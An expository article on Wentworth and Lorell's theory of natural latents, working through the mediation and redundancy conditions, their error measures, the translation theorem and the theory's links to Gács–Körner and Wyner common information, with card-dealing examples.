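# Natural latents: the mediation and redundancy conditions

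## Observables, latents and the two conditions

A natural latent is a hidden variable that carries everything several pieces of data have in common, and that an observer can work out from any one of those pieces. Temperature is the standard physical example. Two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium depend on each other only through the temperature they share, and an observer can find that temperature by measuring either one. John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed the definition in December 2023. They wanted to know when two observers who explain the same data differently must still have a concept in common.

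Statisticians call a variable latent when a model contains it but nobody measures it directly. For instance, a psychologist who gives many people a battery of tests may explain the scores by a few unmeasured factors. The data do not determine which latent variables to use, because two models can make all the same predictions with quite different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) take this problem of indeterminacy from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and counter it with the fact that language works. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell also ask when a scientific concept will survive the replacement of the theory it came from, and when people and AI systems can translate each other's concepts.

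### Two agents and one distribution

A random variable is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. For example, the roll of a fair die takes each of six values with probability 1/6. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values of several random variables. Suppose a dealer tosses a fair coin to choose between red and black, then puts one card of that colour into each of two envelopes, choosing each card's suit with a separate fair toss. Let X1 be the suit in the first envelope and X2 the suit in the second. Their joint distribution has sixteen entries, one for each pair of suits. The eight pairs that match in colour have probability 1/8 each, and the other eight, such as hearts with spades, have probability 0.

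X1 and X2 are the observables. Alice explains them by a latent, the colour. In Bob's model, the dealer draws the first card from all four suits and then finds a second card to match its colour, so his latent is the suit in the first envelope. Both models reproduce the sixteen probabilities exactly. Alice can compute her latent from Bob's, since hearts means red, but Bob cannot compute his from Alice's, since red could mean hearts or diamonds. If Alice had picked the suit in the second envelope as her latent, neither could have computed the other's latent from their own.

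In this theory, a latent is a rule P(Λ|X) that adds a variable Λ to the observables X. P(X) stays fixed, so the rule determines the joint distribution P(X,Λ) = P(X)P(Λ|X). The rule can be deterministic, as when a card's suit being hearts gives the color red with probability 1, or it can be probabilistic. For example, a hundred rolls of a die still leave uncertainty about its bias, so the latent "bias of the die" is the rule that maps each record of rolls to a probability distribution over the bias.

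Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions Alice can be sure, without knowing which latent Bob uses, that her latent is a function of his. They assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables and agree on how to divide the data into X1 and X2. These parts are typically separated in space or time, although the mathematics does not require it. They also assume that Bob's latent, like Alice's, accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2. Bob may use any latent that does this.

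Alice is guaranteed that her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when she can recover it from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. This condition is necessary because Bob is free to choose the suit in either envelope as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2. It is sufficient because, by a theorem, any latent that accounts for all the dependence between the observables determines every variable that can be recovered from each observable alone.

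Agreement on P(X) is a strong assumption, but it applies only to the observables in question, and the two agents may disagree about everything else. The theorems allow small errors in the conditions on the latents, but they do not allow even slight differences between the agents' predictions about the observables.

### Entropy, information and divergence

The theory measures small errors using quantities from information theory. The entropy of a random variable, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x), is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. The suit in the first envelope has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The colour's entropy is 1 bit. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains entropy through data compression. If each outcome gets its own binary string, and no string is the beginning of another, the shortest possible average string length is close to the entropy.

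Conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Given the colour, the suit in the first envelope still has two equally likely values, so H(X1|colour) = 1 bit. The suit determines the colour, so H(colour|X1) = 0. For variables with a countable set of values, a conditional entropy of zero means that the first variable is a function of the second, except in cases of probability zero. Conditional entropy can therefore express "Alice's latent is a function of Bob's" numerically. H(X|Y) is at most H(X), because learning Y never raises the uncertainty about X on average.

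The mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X on average, and it is the same if X and Y are swapped. A player who opens the second envelope learns the colour of the first card but nothing else about it, so the uncertainty about X1 falls from 2 bits to 1, and I(X1;X2) = 1 bit.

Two variables are conditionally independent given Λ when P(x1,x2|λ) = P(x1|λ)P(x2|λ) for all their values and every λ of positive probability. Given red, the pair (hearts, diamonds) has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2, and the other pairs work the same way. The conditional mutual information, I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1|Λ) − H(X1|X2,Λ), measures the dependence that remains given Λ, and is zero exactly when the two variables are conditionally independent. When Λ is the colour, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so a player who knows that the cards are red learns nothing about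 the first card's suit by looking at the second.

The last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 (P(x)/Q(x)), which measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q used in its place. It is the average number of bits wasted when a code built for Q encodes data from P. Treating a coin that lands heads three times in four as if it were fair wastes 0.19 bits per toss. The reverse mistake wastes 0.21, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one that treats the two variables as independent. For the envelopes, independence would give every pair of suits probability 1/16. The true distribution gives half of the pairs twice that probability, 1/8, and the rest 0, so the divergence is log2 2 = 1 bit, as before.

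### Mediation and redundancy

The first condition on a latent is mediation. For observables X1, ..., Xn it requires

P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1|Λ) × ... × P(Xn|Λ),

which is conditional independence extended to n variables. A latent that satisfies it is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell give many rolls of a die of unknown bias as their standard example. The rolls are dependent as long as the bias is unknown, because a run of sixes makes another six more likely, and they are independent given the bias.

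The second condition is redundancy. It requires functions f1, ..., fn such that, with probability 1,

Λ = fi(Xi) for every i.

Each observable alone must be enough to compute the latent, and all of them must yield the same answer. A latent of this kind is a redund, a word the two authors coined. In their example, a photograph of a bicycle is cut into small patches, and the bicycle's colour is a redund over the patches to the extent that it can be determined from any one of them. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund.

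Either condition alone is easy to meet, whatever the data. The complete data (X1, ..., Xn) always mediate, because no observable can vary once all their values are fixed. With two observables, X1 alone mediates, because once X1 is known it cannot vary with X2. A constant always satisfies redundancy, because it can be recovered from any observable. Every distribution therefore has mediators and redunds, so knowing that they exist reveals little about a particular distribution. A latent that meets both conditions is much rarer, and many distributions have one only in an approximate sense.

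Redundancy limits how much a latent can contain, and discarding information never breaks it, because any function of a redund is also a redund. Mediation does not set a corresponding minimum, because adding a fact about how the observables combine can create dependence where there was none. Suppose Alice adds to the colour whether the two suits are the same. Her latent now contains strictly more than before, but it no longer mediates. Given "red, same suit", a heart in the first envelope guarantees a heart in the second, so a full bit of dependence has returned.

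### Errors

Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate ones. Each condition has an error, measured in bits, that is zero when the condition holds. Redundancy comes in two versions, each with its own error. The table gives the error formulas for two observables, with their values for four latents over the envelopes. The third latent is the colour together with the result of a coin toss unrelated to the cards.

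| Error | Formula | A constant | Colour | Colour and coin | Both suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X1;X2∣Λ) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic redundancy | H(Λ∣X1) and H(Λ∣X2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stochastic redundancy | I(Λ;X1∣X2) and I(Λ;X2∣X1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The constant leaves the whole of the shared bit unexplained. The pair of suits explains it but fails redundancy, because one envelope doesn't reveal which of two suits is in the other. Only the colour has zero mediation error and zero redundancy error. A latent is natural to within ε when its mediation error and its redundancy errors, of whichever version is in use, are all at most ε. For more than two observables, the mediation error is the KL divergence of the true joint distribution from the one in which the observables are independent given Λ. For two observables, this reduces to the formula in the table.

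By a standard inequality, the best guess at Λ from Xi is wrong with probability at most half the deterministic error H(Λ|Xi), measured in bits. If the error is 0.1 bits, the probability of a wrong guess is therefore at most 5%.

### Weak redundancy

Redundancy is a strong condition when there are many observables, because Λ must be recoverable from each one alone. Weak redundancy requires only that Λ be recoverable from the remaining observables when any one is left out. With two observables the conditions are the same, because only one observable remains when the other is left out.

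With three observables, weak and strong redundancy can differ. Suppose a fair coin is tossed three times and each of three witnesses sees a different pair of tosses. Let Λ be the full record of the tosses. Any two witnesses can reconstruct Λ together, so weak redundancy holds exactly. Strong redundancy fails because each witness alone lacks one bit. Λ also satisfies mediation, because it determines what every witness saw. It is therefore a natural latent only in the weak sense.

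The die of unknown bias shows why the difference matters in practice. Out of 1,000 rolls, any 999 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but a single roll gives almost no information about it. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an example of approximate redundancy, but it illustrates the weak form. Their formal definition in the same paper requires that the latent be recoverable from each observable alone. They then suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. This brings the example much closer to the formal definition and also improves the guarantees, which get worse as the number of observables grows.

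Other choices lie between these two. A commenter on the August 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposes specifying which groups of observables suffice to recover the latent in each case. Strong redundancy requires each observable to suffice on its own, while weak redundancy requires every group that omits just one observable to suffice. The commenter prefers many groups, each as small as possible.

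### The deterministic and the stochastic definition

The table's two redundancy errors belong to two definitions of a natural latent, which share the mediation condition. In the deterministic definition, the one stated above, each observable fixes the value of Λ. The stochastic definition asks for less. For two observables it requires

P(Λ|X1,X2) = P(Λ|X1) = P(Λ|X2),

so that someone who has seen one observable learns nothing further about Λ from the other. That person may still be very unsure what Λ is.

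The weaker, stochastic requirement allows a natural latent to contain any amount of noise unrelated to the data, as the latent made of colour and coin shows. One envelope reveals the colour, the second adds nothing, and neither gives any information about the coin. The stochastic errors are therefore zero, while the deterministic error is one bit, all of it from the coin. With ten such coins, the deterministic error would be 10 bits and the stochastic errors would still be zero.

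The irrelevant part need not look like noise. Another comment on the August 2025 post gives the example of a mirror that may fog and skin that may show goose pimples, depending on the temperature. Suppose there are eight equally likely temperatures, the mirror fogs at the upper four, and the skin shows goose pimples at the lower four. Temperature then mediates, and the mirror and the skin carry the same information about it, so it is a stochastic natural latent with zero error. But four temperatures remain possible after seeing the mirror, a deterministic error of 2 bits. The variable "upper or lower half" satisfies both definitions. As the discussion under the post shows, the example depends on the two signals dividing the temperatures at nearly the same point. If the mirror fogged only at the top two, it would give information about the temperature that the skin did not, and the stochastic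 condition would fail too.

Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger. This follows because I(Λ;X1|X2) = H(Λ|X2) − H(Λ|X1,X2), which is at most H(Λ|X2). The deterministic definition is stricter, but it requires specifying how finely a latent is measured. No finite number of rolls determines the bias of a die exactly, so the 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* repeatedly says that 1,000 rolls determine the bias "to reasonable precision".

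According to that post, the stricter definition makes proofs shorter and error bounds better. Two deterministic natural latents over the same observables are at least approximately functions of each other, whereas two stochastic ones may contain quite different noise and agree only in what they convey about the observables. But under the stricter definition we can no longer use resampling, a technique that replaces a latent with a fresh random draw from P(Λ|X), so that any connection between the latent and the rest of the world runs through the observables. The fresh draw usually adds randomness, which only the stochastic definition allows.

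### How the definition changed

Wentworth and Lorell's December 2023 post used the stochastic definition. It called the second condition "insensitivity", and for more than two observables it required only the weak form, in which Λ is insensitive to any one observable given all the others. A June 2024 addendum showed that natural latents which are nearly functions of the data are nearly unique. The post on the deterministic version followed within weeks, and by then the second condition was called redundancy.

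The two-agent question also changed. In a draft dated March 17, 2025, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's, meaning that Alice's latent adds no information about the observables once Bob's is known. The condition in the September 5, 2025 paper is stronger. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, so the paper uses the deterministic definition and the strong form of redundancy. The 2023 post and the 2025 paper therefore use the same name for two rather different conditions.

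The stricter definition loses no generality in the exact case, because whenever a stochastic natural latent exists over two observables, a deterministic one exists too. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the same holds in the approximate case. They announced their own proof that August, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. Lorell published a computer-checked proof in August 2026. It covers any two observables with finitely many values, and shows that some deterministic latent has total error at most a fixed constant times that of the best stochastic one.

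## A probability table that splits into blocks: the exact case

When two observables have an exact natural latent, their joint probability table splits into rectangular blocks, with zeros everywhere else. For example, suppose the dealer's coin in the envelope game now comes up red with probability 0.7, and the suits are numbered 1 to 4 in the order hearts, diamonds, spades, clubs. Then X1 and X2 are both in {1,2} with probability 0.7 and both in {3,4} with probability 0.3. Within each block, they are uniform and independent.

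| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Let B be the block label, "red" for the upper-left block and "black" for the lower-right one. Like the colour in the original game, B meets both conditions. Either envelope alone determines B. Given red, each of the four possible pairs has probability 0.175/0.7 = 1/4, and given black, each has probability 0.075/0.3 = 1/4, so the envelopes are independent given B.

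The label's entropy is −0.7 log2 0.7 − 0.3 log2 0.3, or 0.88 bits. The entropy of X1 is one bit more, 1.88 bits, because there are two equally likely suits of each colour. A player who opens the second envelope learns the colour and is left with that one bit, so I(X1;X2) is also 0.88 bits. The two numbers agree because B is a function of X1 and also of X2, and for any such variable

I(X1;X2) = H(B) + I(X1;X2|B).

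The last term is the mediation error, so a redund is a natural latent exactly when its entropy equals the mutual information of the observables.

### Finding the blocks

The blocks may be hard to see in a larger table whose rows and columns are in arbitrary order. Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, finds them with a graph. Its points are the cells of positive probability, and a line joins two cells if they share a row or column. The blocks are the graph's connected components, so two cells are in the same block exactly when a path of lines connects them. In the card table, the cell (1,1) connects directly to (1,2) and (2,1), and through either of them to (2,2). No line joins a red cell to a black one, so red and black cells are in different blocks.

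*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) describes the same blocks using a random walk. The walk starts at a value of X1, moves to a value of X2 drawn given that X1, then to a new value of X1 drawn given that X2, and so on. A walk that starts at hearts can reach diamonds but never spades.

Every exact redund is a function of the block label. Suppose that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. Two positive cells in the same row have the same X1, and two in the same column have the same X2, so in either case they have the same Λ. Following the lines from cell to cell shows that Λ is constant on each block. The label itself is always a redund, because the positive cells in any one row or column all belong to the same block. Every table therefore has a largest redund, its block label, whose entropy information theorists call the Gács–Körner common information. Apart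 from renaming their values, the only exact redunds of the card table are a constant and the colour.

A redund that merges two blocks can't mediate. If Λ had the same value for red and black, then X1 could be hearts and X2 could be spades given that value. Independence given Λ would make the probability of (hearts, spades) positive, but in the table it is zero. The full block label is therefore the only redund that can mediate, and it does so when X1 and X2 are independent within every block. In general, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables satisfy this condition.

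Wentworth and Lorell state the same criterion without a table. They call f1(X1) = f2(X2) a deterministic constraint between the observables, and an exact natural latent exists when the observables are independent given the value of such a constraint. To extend the method to more than two observables, we join two possible outcomes whenever they agree on at least one observable. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

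### Breaking the criterion

The criterion can fail because a block isn't a full rectangle. Suppose the dealer never puts diamonds in both envelopes, and the other three red pairs split the 0.7 probability equally. The red block is now L-shaped. Its three cells are still connected, since (1,2) and (2,1) both connect to (1,1), so the label doesn't change. But given red, diamonds in the first envelope now guarantee hearts in the second. The mutual information between the two suits within the red block is 0.25 bits, and since that block comes up 70% of the time, the mediation error is 0.18 bits.

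A full rectangle can also fail the mediation condition if the observables are correlated inside it. Suppose the two matching red pairs have probability 0.28 each and the two mixed pairs 0.07 each. All four cells are positive, but a player who knows that the cards are red can guess the second suit from the first correctly four times in five. The mediation error is 0.19 bits.

Alice can't repair either table by choosing a more detailed latent. If she adds the suit of the first card to the colour, her latent mediates, but the second envelope doesn't determine it. Every redund is a function of the colour, and the colour alone doesn't mediate.

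Csirmaz shows that whenever the criterion fails, the table has two rows and two columns that cross in four cells with one of two faults. Either exactly one of the four cells is zero, or all four are positive and the products of the diagonally opposite cells differ. In the correlated block, those products are 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.078, and 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.005. Csirmaz also proves that in any such table the errors of a latent can't all be made arbitrarily small, even under the stochastic definition.

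If every cell in a table is positive, the whole table is one block and the label is constant. An exact natural latent then exists only if X1 and X2 are independent, which leaves no dependence for a latent to explain. Dependent observables therefore need zeros in their table to have an exact natural latent.

This makes the exact theory fragile. Suppose that in one deal in 1,000 the dealer ignores the coin and fills each envelope with a suit picked at random from all four. The colours in the two envelopes then differ in one deal in 2,000, every cell of the table is positive, and the two blocks merge into one.

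| Version of the table | Entropy of the block label | I(X1;X2) | Mediation error of the block label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| L-shaped red block | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| Correlated red block | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| One random deal in a thousand | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The random deals hardly change the mutual information, but they reduce the largest exact redund from 0.88 bits to zero. The colour of the first card is still an approximate natural latent. It still mediates exactly, the first envelope still determines it, and the second envelope leaves only 0.006 bits of uncertainty about it.

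A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's December 2023 post doubted that zero probabilities matter, because one can always add a little noise to every variable. Someone replied in the comments that approximate natural latents need probabilities close to zero in the same places. If one chunk of a gas indicates a temperature of 10°C, another chunk must be very unlikely to indicate 20°C. If the second reading were at all likely, a single chunk would not be enough to find the temperature.

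### Any mediator determines any redund

The central theorem relates two latents over the same observables X1, ..., Xn, with n at least 2. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redund, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe between X1 and X2, the only route information can take from one to the other. A redund is information present at both ends. It must have gone through the pipe, so someone who looks only at the pipe can also find it.

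In the exact case, X1 and X2 are independent given any value of Λ, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal Λ′, so they always equal each other. Independent variables that are always equal must be constant. If Λ′ could still be either red or black given Λ, then f1(X1) would sometimes be red while f2(X2) was black. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′. The theorem also holds approximately, with an error that depends on the errors of the two conditions.

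In the card table, the mediators include the colour, the first suit, the second suit and the pair of suits. The theorem guarantees that each determines the colour, which is easy to check. It also applies to mediators that nobody has thought of yet, which makes it useful for comparing agents whose models are unknown.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Because it is a redund, it is a function of every mediator, which makes it the smallest mediator. In the card table, any variable that makes the two envelopes independent once we know its value must determine at least the colour. Because the natural latent is also a mediator, it determines every redund, which makes it the largest redund. Anything the players can each work out separately and are certain to agree on is therefore a function of the colour.

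These two properties make a natural latent unique up to the names of its values. If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same observables, each is a function of the other. For example, Alice's latent may take the values "red" and "black" where Bob's takes 0 and 1.

A table with no natural latent can have a largest redund without having a smallest mediator. In the L-shaped table, the colour is the largest redund, but none of the many mediators is determined by all the others. X1 and X2 both mediate, so a smallest mediator would have to be a function of each. It would then be a redund, and no redund in that table mediates.

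Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties may explain why different minds arrive at the same concepts. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel has a reason to keep only the smallest mediator. A system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail has a reason to track what is present in all of them, and the largest redund is the most it can track. When a natural latent exists, both kinds of system end up with the same variable. This is an argument about what we should expect, and the theorem doesn't show that any actual system learns its latents this way.

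### The translation theorem

Suppose that the two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, and that each agent's latent mediates between X1 and X2. By the same theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund, so any mediator Bob uses determines it. Conversely, suppose every mediator Bob could use determines Alice's latent. X1 and X2 are both mediators, so her latent must be a function of each. This is the redundancy condition, and her latent mediates by assumption, so it is natural. If Bob's latent is also natural, each of them can translate the other's latent into their own.

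The guarantee has to cover every latent that Bob might use. If Alice's latent is the first suit, which isn't a natural latent, she can still compute it from Bob's if his happens to be the pair of suits. We must also assume that Alice's own latent mediates. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of anything Bob has, and the guarantee would be useless.

### Testing the assumptions

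In the card table, a slight disagreement about probabilities matters little. If Alice believes the original table and Bob allows for the random deals, his latent may be the first suit, and the colour Alice reads from it will match the second card in all but one deal out of 2,000. With larger observables, a small disagreement can matter much more. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel whose input and output are a million bits each. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50. The KL divergence between their distributions is therefore only about 50 bits in either direction. The whole input is a natural latent for Alice and a constant is one for Bob, both with errors of about a billionth of a bit. Alice can't compute her latent from Bob's,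 because hers contains a million bits and his contains none.

Readers disagreed about whether this is a defect. One pointed out that a short paper can report an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain, and that people who read it may then rightly change their concepts. On this view, a few bits of evidence should be able to replace one natural latent with another. The same reader doubted that realistic agents would look for a single latent across two incompatible hypotheses. They might instead keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis.

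The post offers a partial repair, which builds the latent by redrawing each observable at random given all the others. Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits in what they contain, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of a latent implies about the data. An addition to the post proves a general bound for latents built this way, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

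The second assumption is that the agents divide the data in the same way. Suppose Bob's first observable is the colour, and his second records whether each card has an odd or an even number. Together these contain the same data as the two envelopes. But the numbers' parities are independent of the colour, so Bob has no dependence to explain, and his natural latent is a constant. Alice can't recover the colour from a constant.

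The third assumption, that Bob's latent mediates, rules out some models that predict accurately. For example, Bob might have no latent and just store the probability of each second suit given each first suit. His model reproduces all sixteen entries of the table, but it contains no variable from which Alice could compute the colour without looking at the cards. Wentworth and Lorell defend the assumption by arguing that people who build a model with latents usually want those latents to explain all the interactions between the observables.

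Everyday concepts may not be mediators. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post gives the example of "human". Women resemble one another in ways that humans in general don't, and so do children, so individual humans remain dependent given only what all humans share. A latent that made them independent would have to include all such subgroups, and the commenter finds this too unwieldy to be what we mean by "human". If Bob's concept is the simpler one, it isn't a mediator, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem could still apply to all of Bob's latents taken together, if his concepts of women, children and the rest jointly explain the dependence.

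### Adding noise to the label

Under the stochastic definition, the colour together with an unrelated coin toss is also an exact natural latent, as it was in the original game. This pair isn't a function of the data, because a player who has opened both envelopes still can't tell how the coin landed.

In the exact case, every stochastic natural latent has this form. The argument is nearly the same as for redunds. A lemma in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* assigns each value of X1 and each value of X2 the distribution of Λ given that value. Under the stochastic condition, a value of X1 and a value of X2 that can occur together share the same distribution of Λ, so this distribution is the same throughout a block. Λ can therefore depend on the data only through the label.

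Mediation also requires Λ to reveal the label. If some value of Λ were possible under both colours, then given that value, one card's colour would still predict the other's. An exact stochastic natural latent is thus the block label plus noise that carries no further information about the data. Dropping the noise leaves the label, which is a deterministic natural latent, so in the exact case the stricter deterministic definition can be met whenever the stochastic one can.

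Noise complicates the comparison of two agents, because one agent's noise may be connected with the other's latent. Suppose Alice's latent is the colour and a fair coin toss. Bob's latent is a bit that is 1 if the coin shows heads and the first card is odd, or if the coin shows tails and the card is even, and 0 otherwise. Bob's bit on its own gives no information about the cards, so it satisfies stochastic redundancy exactly. But someone who knows Alice's latent can combine her coin with Bob's bit to learn whether the first card is odd or even, which Alice's latent doesn't reveal. Her latent therefore doesn't capture everything Bob's can convey about the cards, even though hers is natural and his satisfies redundancy.

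To exclude such cases, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also assumes, in the stochastic version of the theorem, that the two latents are independent given the data. Wentworth and Lorell meet this requirement by resampling. Alice discards her coin toss and makes a new one, unrelated to Bob's bit. The deterministic version doesn't need this step because a redund is a function of each observable, so it can't include a separate coin toss.

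## Two noisy copies of one bit: when no exact natural latent exists

Suppose the dealer in the envelope game makes mistakes. The coin still picks the colour of the first card, but in one deal out of ten the second card has the other colour. Let X1 and X2 now be just the colours of the two cards, written as 0 and 1. Then X1 is a fair bit, and X2 is a copy of it that is wrong with probability q = 0.1.

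| | X2 = 0 | X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X1 = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

All four cells are positive, so the table is a single block. The bits are also dependent, so by the block criterion they have no exact natural latent. They still share information. Seeing X2 leaves h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X1, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, so I(X1;X2) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The pair is simple enough that we can calculate how close a latent can come to meeting both conditions.

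### Two kinds of common information

In the 1970s, information theorists proposed two measures of what a pair of variables has in common. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects both to natural latents, one through redunds and the other through mediators.

The Gács–Körner common information, which is the entropy of the block label, comes from a coding problem that Péter Gács and János Körner posed in 1973. Alice sees a long sequence of first bits, and Bob sees the matching sequence of second bits, with each pair drawn independently of the others. Without communicating, each computes a value from their own sequence. The two values must agree with probability approaching 1 as the sequences get longer. The common information is the highest entropy per pair that the agreed value can have.

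Gács and Körner proved that even with long sequences and a small chance of error, the best rate is still the entropy of the block label for a single pair. For the noisy bits, this is 0. If Alice and Bob each report the more common value in a very long sequence, for example, they disagree about 20% of the time, twice as often as on a single bit. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that no function of Alice's sequence can have a correlation above 0.8 with a function of Bob's, so the two of them cannot produce fair bits that disagree less than 10% of the time.

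Aaron Wyner's common information, also from 1975, is the smallest value of I(X1,X2;Λ) over all mediators Λ. In its coding problem, a sender sees both sequences and has to get the first to Alice and the second to Bob. The sender can broadcast one message to both and send each a private message. The three messages must total at least H(X1,X2) = 1.469 bits per pair. Wyner's common information is the length, in bits per pair, of the shortest broadcast that keeps the total at this minimum.

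The sender could broadcast X1, which takes 1 bit, and privately send Bob the 0.469 bits he needs to correct it. Wyner found a shorter broadcast. Let Λ be a fair hidden bit, and produce X1 and X2 by flipping it independently for each copy, with probability a. The copies differ when exactly one flip happens, which has probability 2a(1−a), so a must be about 0.053. Λ mediates exactly because the flips are independent, and it carries

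I(X1,X2;Λ) = H(X1,X2) − H(X1,X2|Λ) = 1 + h(q) − 2h(a) = 0.873 bits.

Wyner proved that no mediator for this pair carries less information. Alice and Bob each need another h(a) = 0.298 bits to correct their copies, which brings the total back to 1.469 bits.

The noisy bits therefore have a Gács–Körner common information of 0, a mutual information of 0.531 bits and a Wyner common information of 0.873 bits. For every pair of variables, the Gács–Körner common information is at most the mutual information, which is at most the Wyner common information. *Mutual Information Bounds for Lossy Common Information* (De Andrade, 2025) shows that mutual information also lies between the two common informations when Alice and Bob accept approximate copies of their sequences.

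### When the three measures coincide

A single identity explains the order. For any latent over any pair of variables,

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The left side is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors, and the last term is the mediation error. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives this "sum rule" by splitting up mutual information in different orders. What X1 adds about Λ once X2 is known is everything the pair conveys about Λ, minus what X2 conveys alone:

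I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(Λ;X2).

What X1 and Λ together convey about X2 doesn't depend on which of them comes first, so

I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

Adding the two equations cancels I(Λ;X2) and gives the sum rule.

For a mediator, the last term of the rule is zero, so the redundancy errors add up to I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2). Errors can't be negative, so every mediator carries at least the mutual information. The smallest total redundancy error a mediator can have is Wyner's common information minus the mutual information, which for the noisy bits is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

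For a redund, the left side is zero, so the rule reduces to the identity from the exact case: the redund's entropy equals the mutual information minus its mediation error. The block label of the noisy bits is constant, so its entropy is zero and its mediation error is the full 0.531 bits.

The Gács–Körner common information therefore equals the mutual information exactly when the block label is a natural latent, as it is in the card table. Wyner's common information then equals the mutual information too, because the label is a mediator and no mediator can carry less information than that. Conversely, if Wyner's common information equals the mutual information, the smallest mediator has no redundancy error, so it is an exact stochastic natural latent. The exact theory then implies that a deterministic one also exists, so the Gács–Körner common information equals the mutual information as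 well.

### The tension region

Many latents satisfy neither condition exactly. To compare them, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, defined the tension region of a pair of variables. They gave each latent three coordinates,

(I(Λ;X1|X2), I(Λ;X2|X1), I(X1;X2|Λ)),

which are the three errors of a stochastic natural latent. The region contains every point that some latent reaches, and for convenience they also include all points with larger coordinates. It contains the origin exactly when a natural latent exists. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran call such a pair "perfectly resolvable", and their definition requires a mediator that is a function of each variable. This is the deterministic natural latent, eleven years before Wentworth and Lorell's first post on the subject.

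Here are four latents over the noisy bits, with their errors in bits.

| Latent | I(Λ;X1∣X2) | I(Λ;X2∣X1) | I(X1;X2∣Λ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| X1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.34 |
| A third noisy copy | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The last latent is a bit that differs from X1 with probability 0.1 and from X2 with the same probability. When X1 and X2 agree, it takes their value with probability 17/18, and when they differ, it is a fair coin toss. All three bits then agree with probability 0.85, and each is the odd one out with probability 0.05. Swapping any two of the bits leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the three errors are equal.

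The region's boundary gives both common informations. The constant is the region's lowest point on the mediation axis, at 0.53, and subtracting 0.53 from the mutual information gives the Gács–Körner value, 0. Among points with no mediation error, Wyner's hidden bit has the smallest sum of coordinates, 0.34, and adding 0.34 to the mutual information gives Wyner's value, 0.87.

The coordinates also measure waste in Wyner's coding problem. If the sender broadcasts Λ and completes each sequence privately, the redundancy errors are the surplus bits that Bob and Alice receive, and the mediation error is the surplus in the sender's total transmission. With Wyner's hidden bit, the sender transmits no more than the minimum, but Alice and Bob each receive 0.873 + 0.298 = 1.171 bits per pair to learn a sequence that contains only 1 bit per pair. With a constant Λ, each receives exactly 1 bit per pair,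 but the sender transmits 2 bits when 1.469 would be enough.

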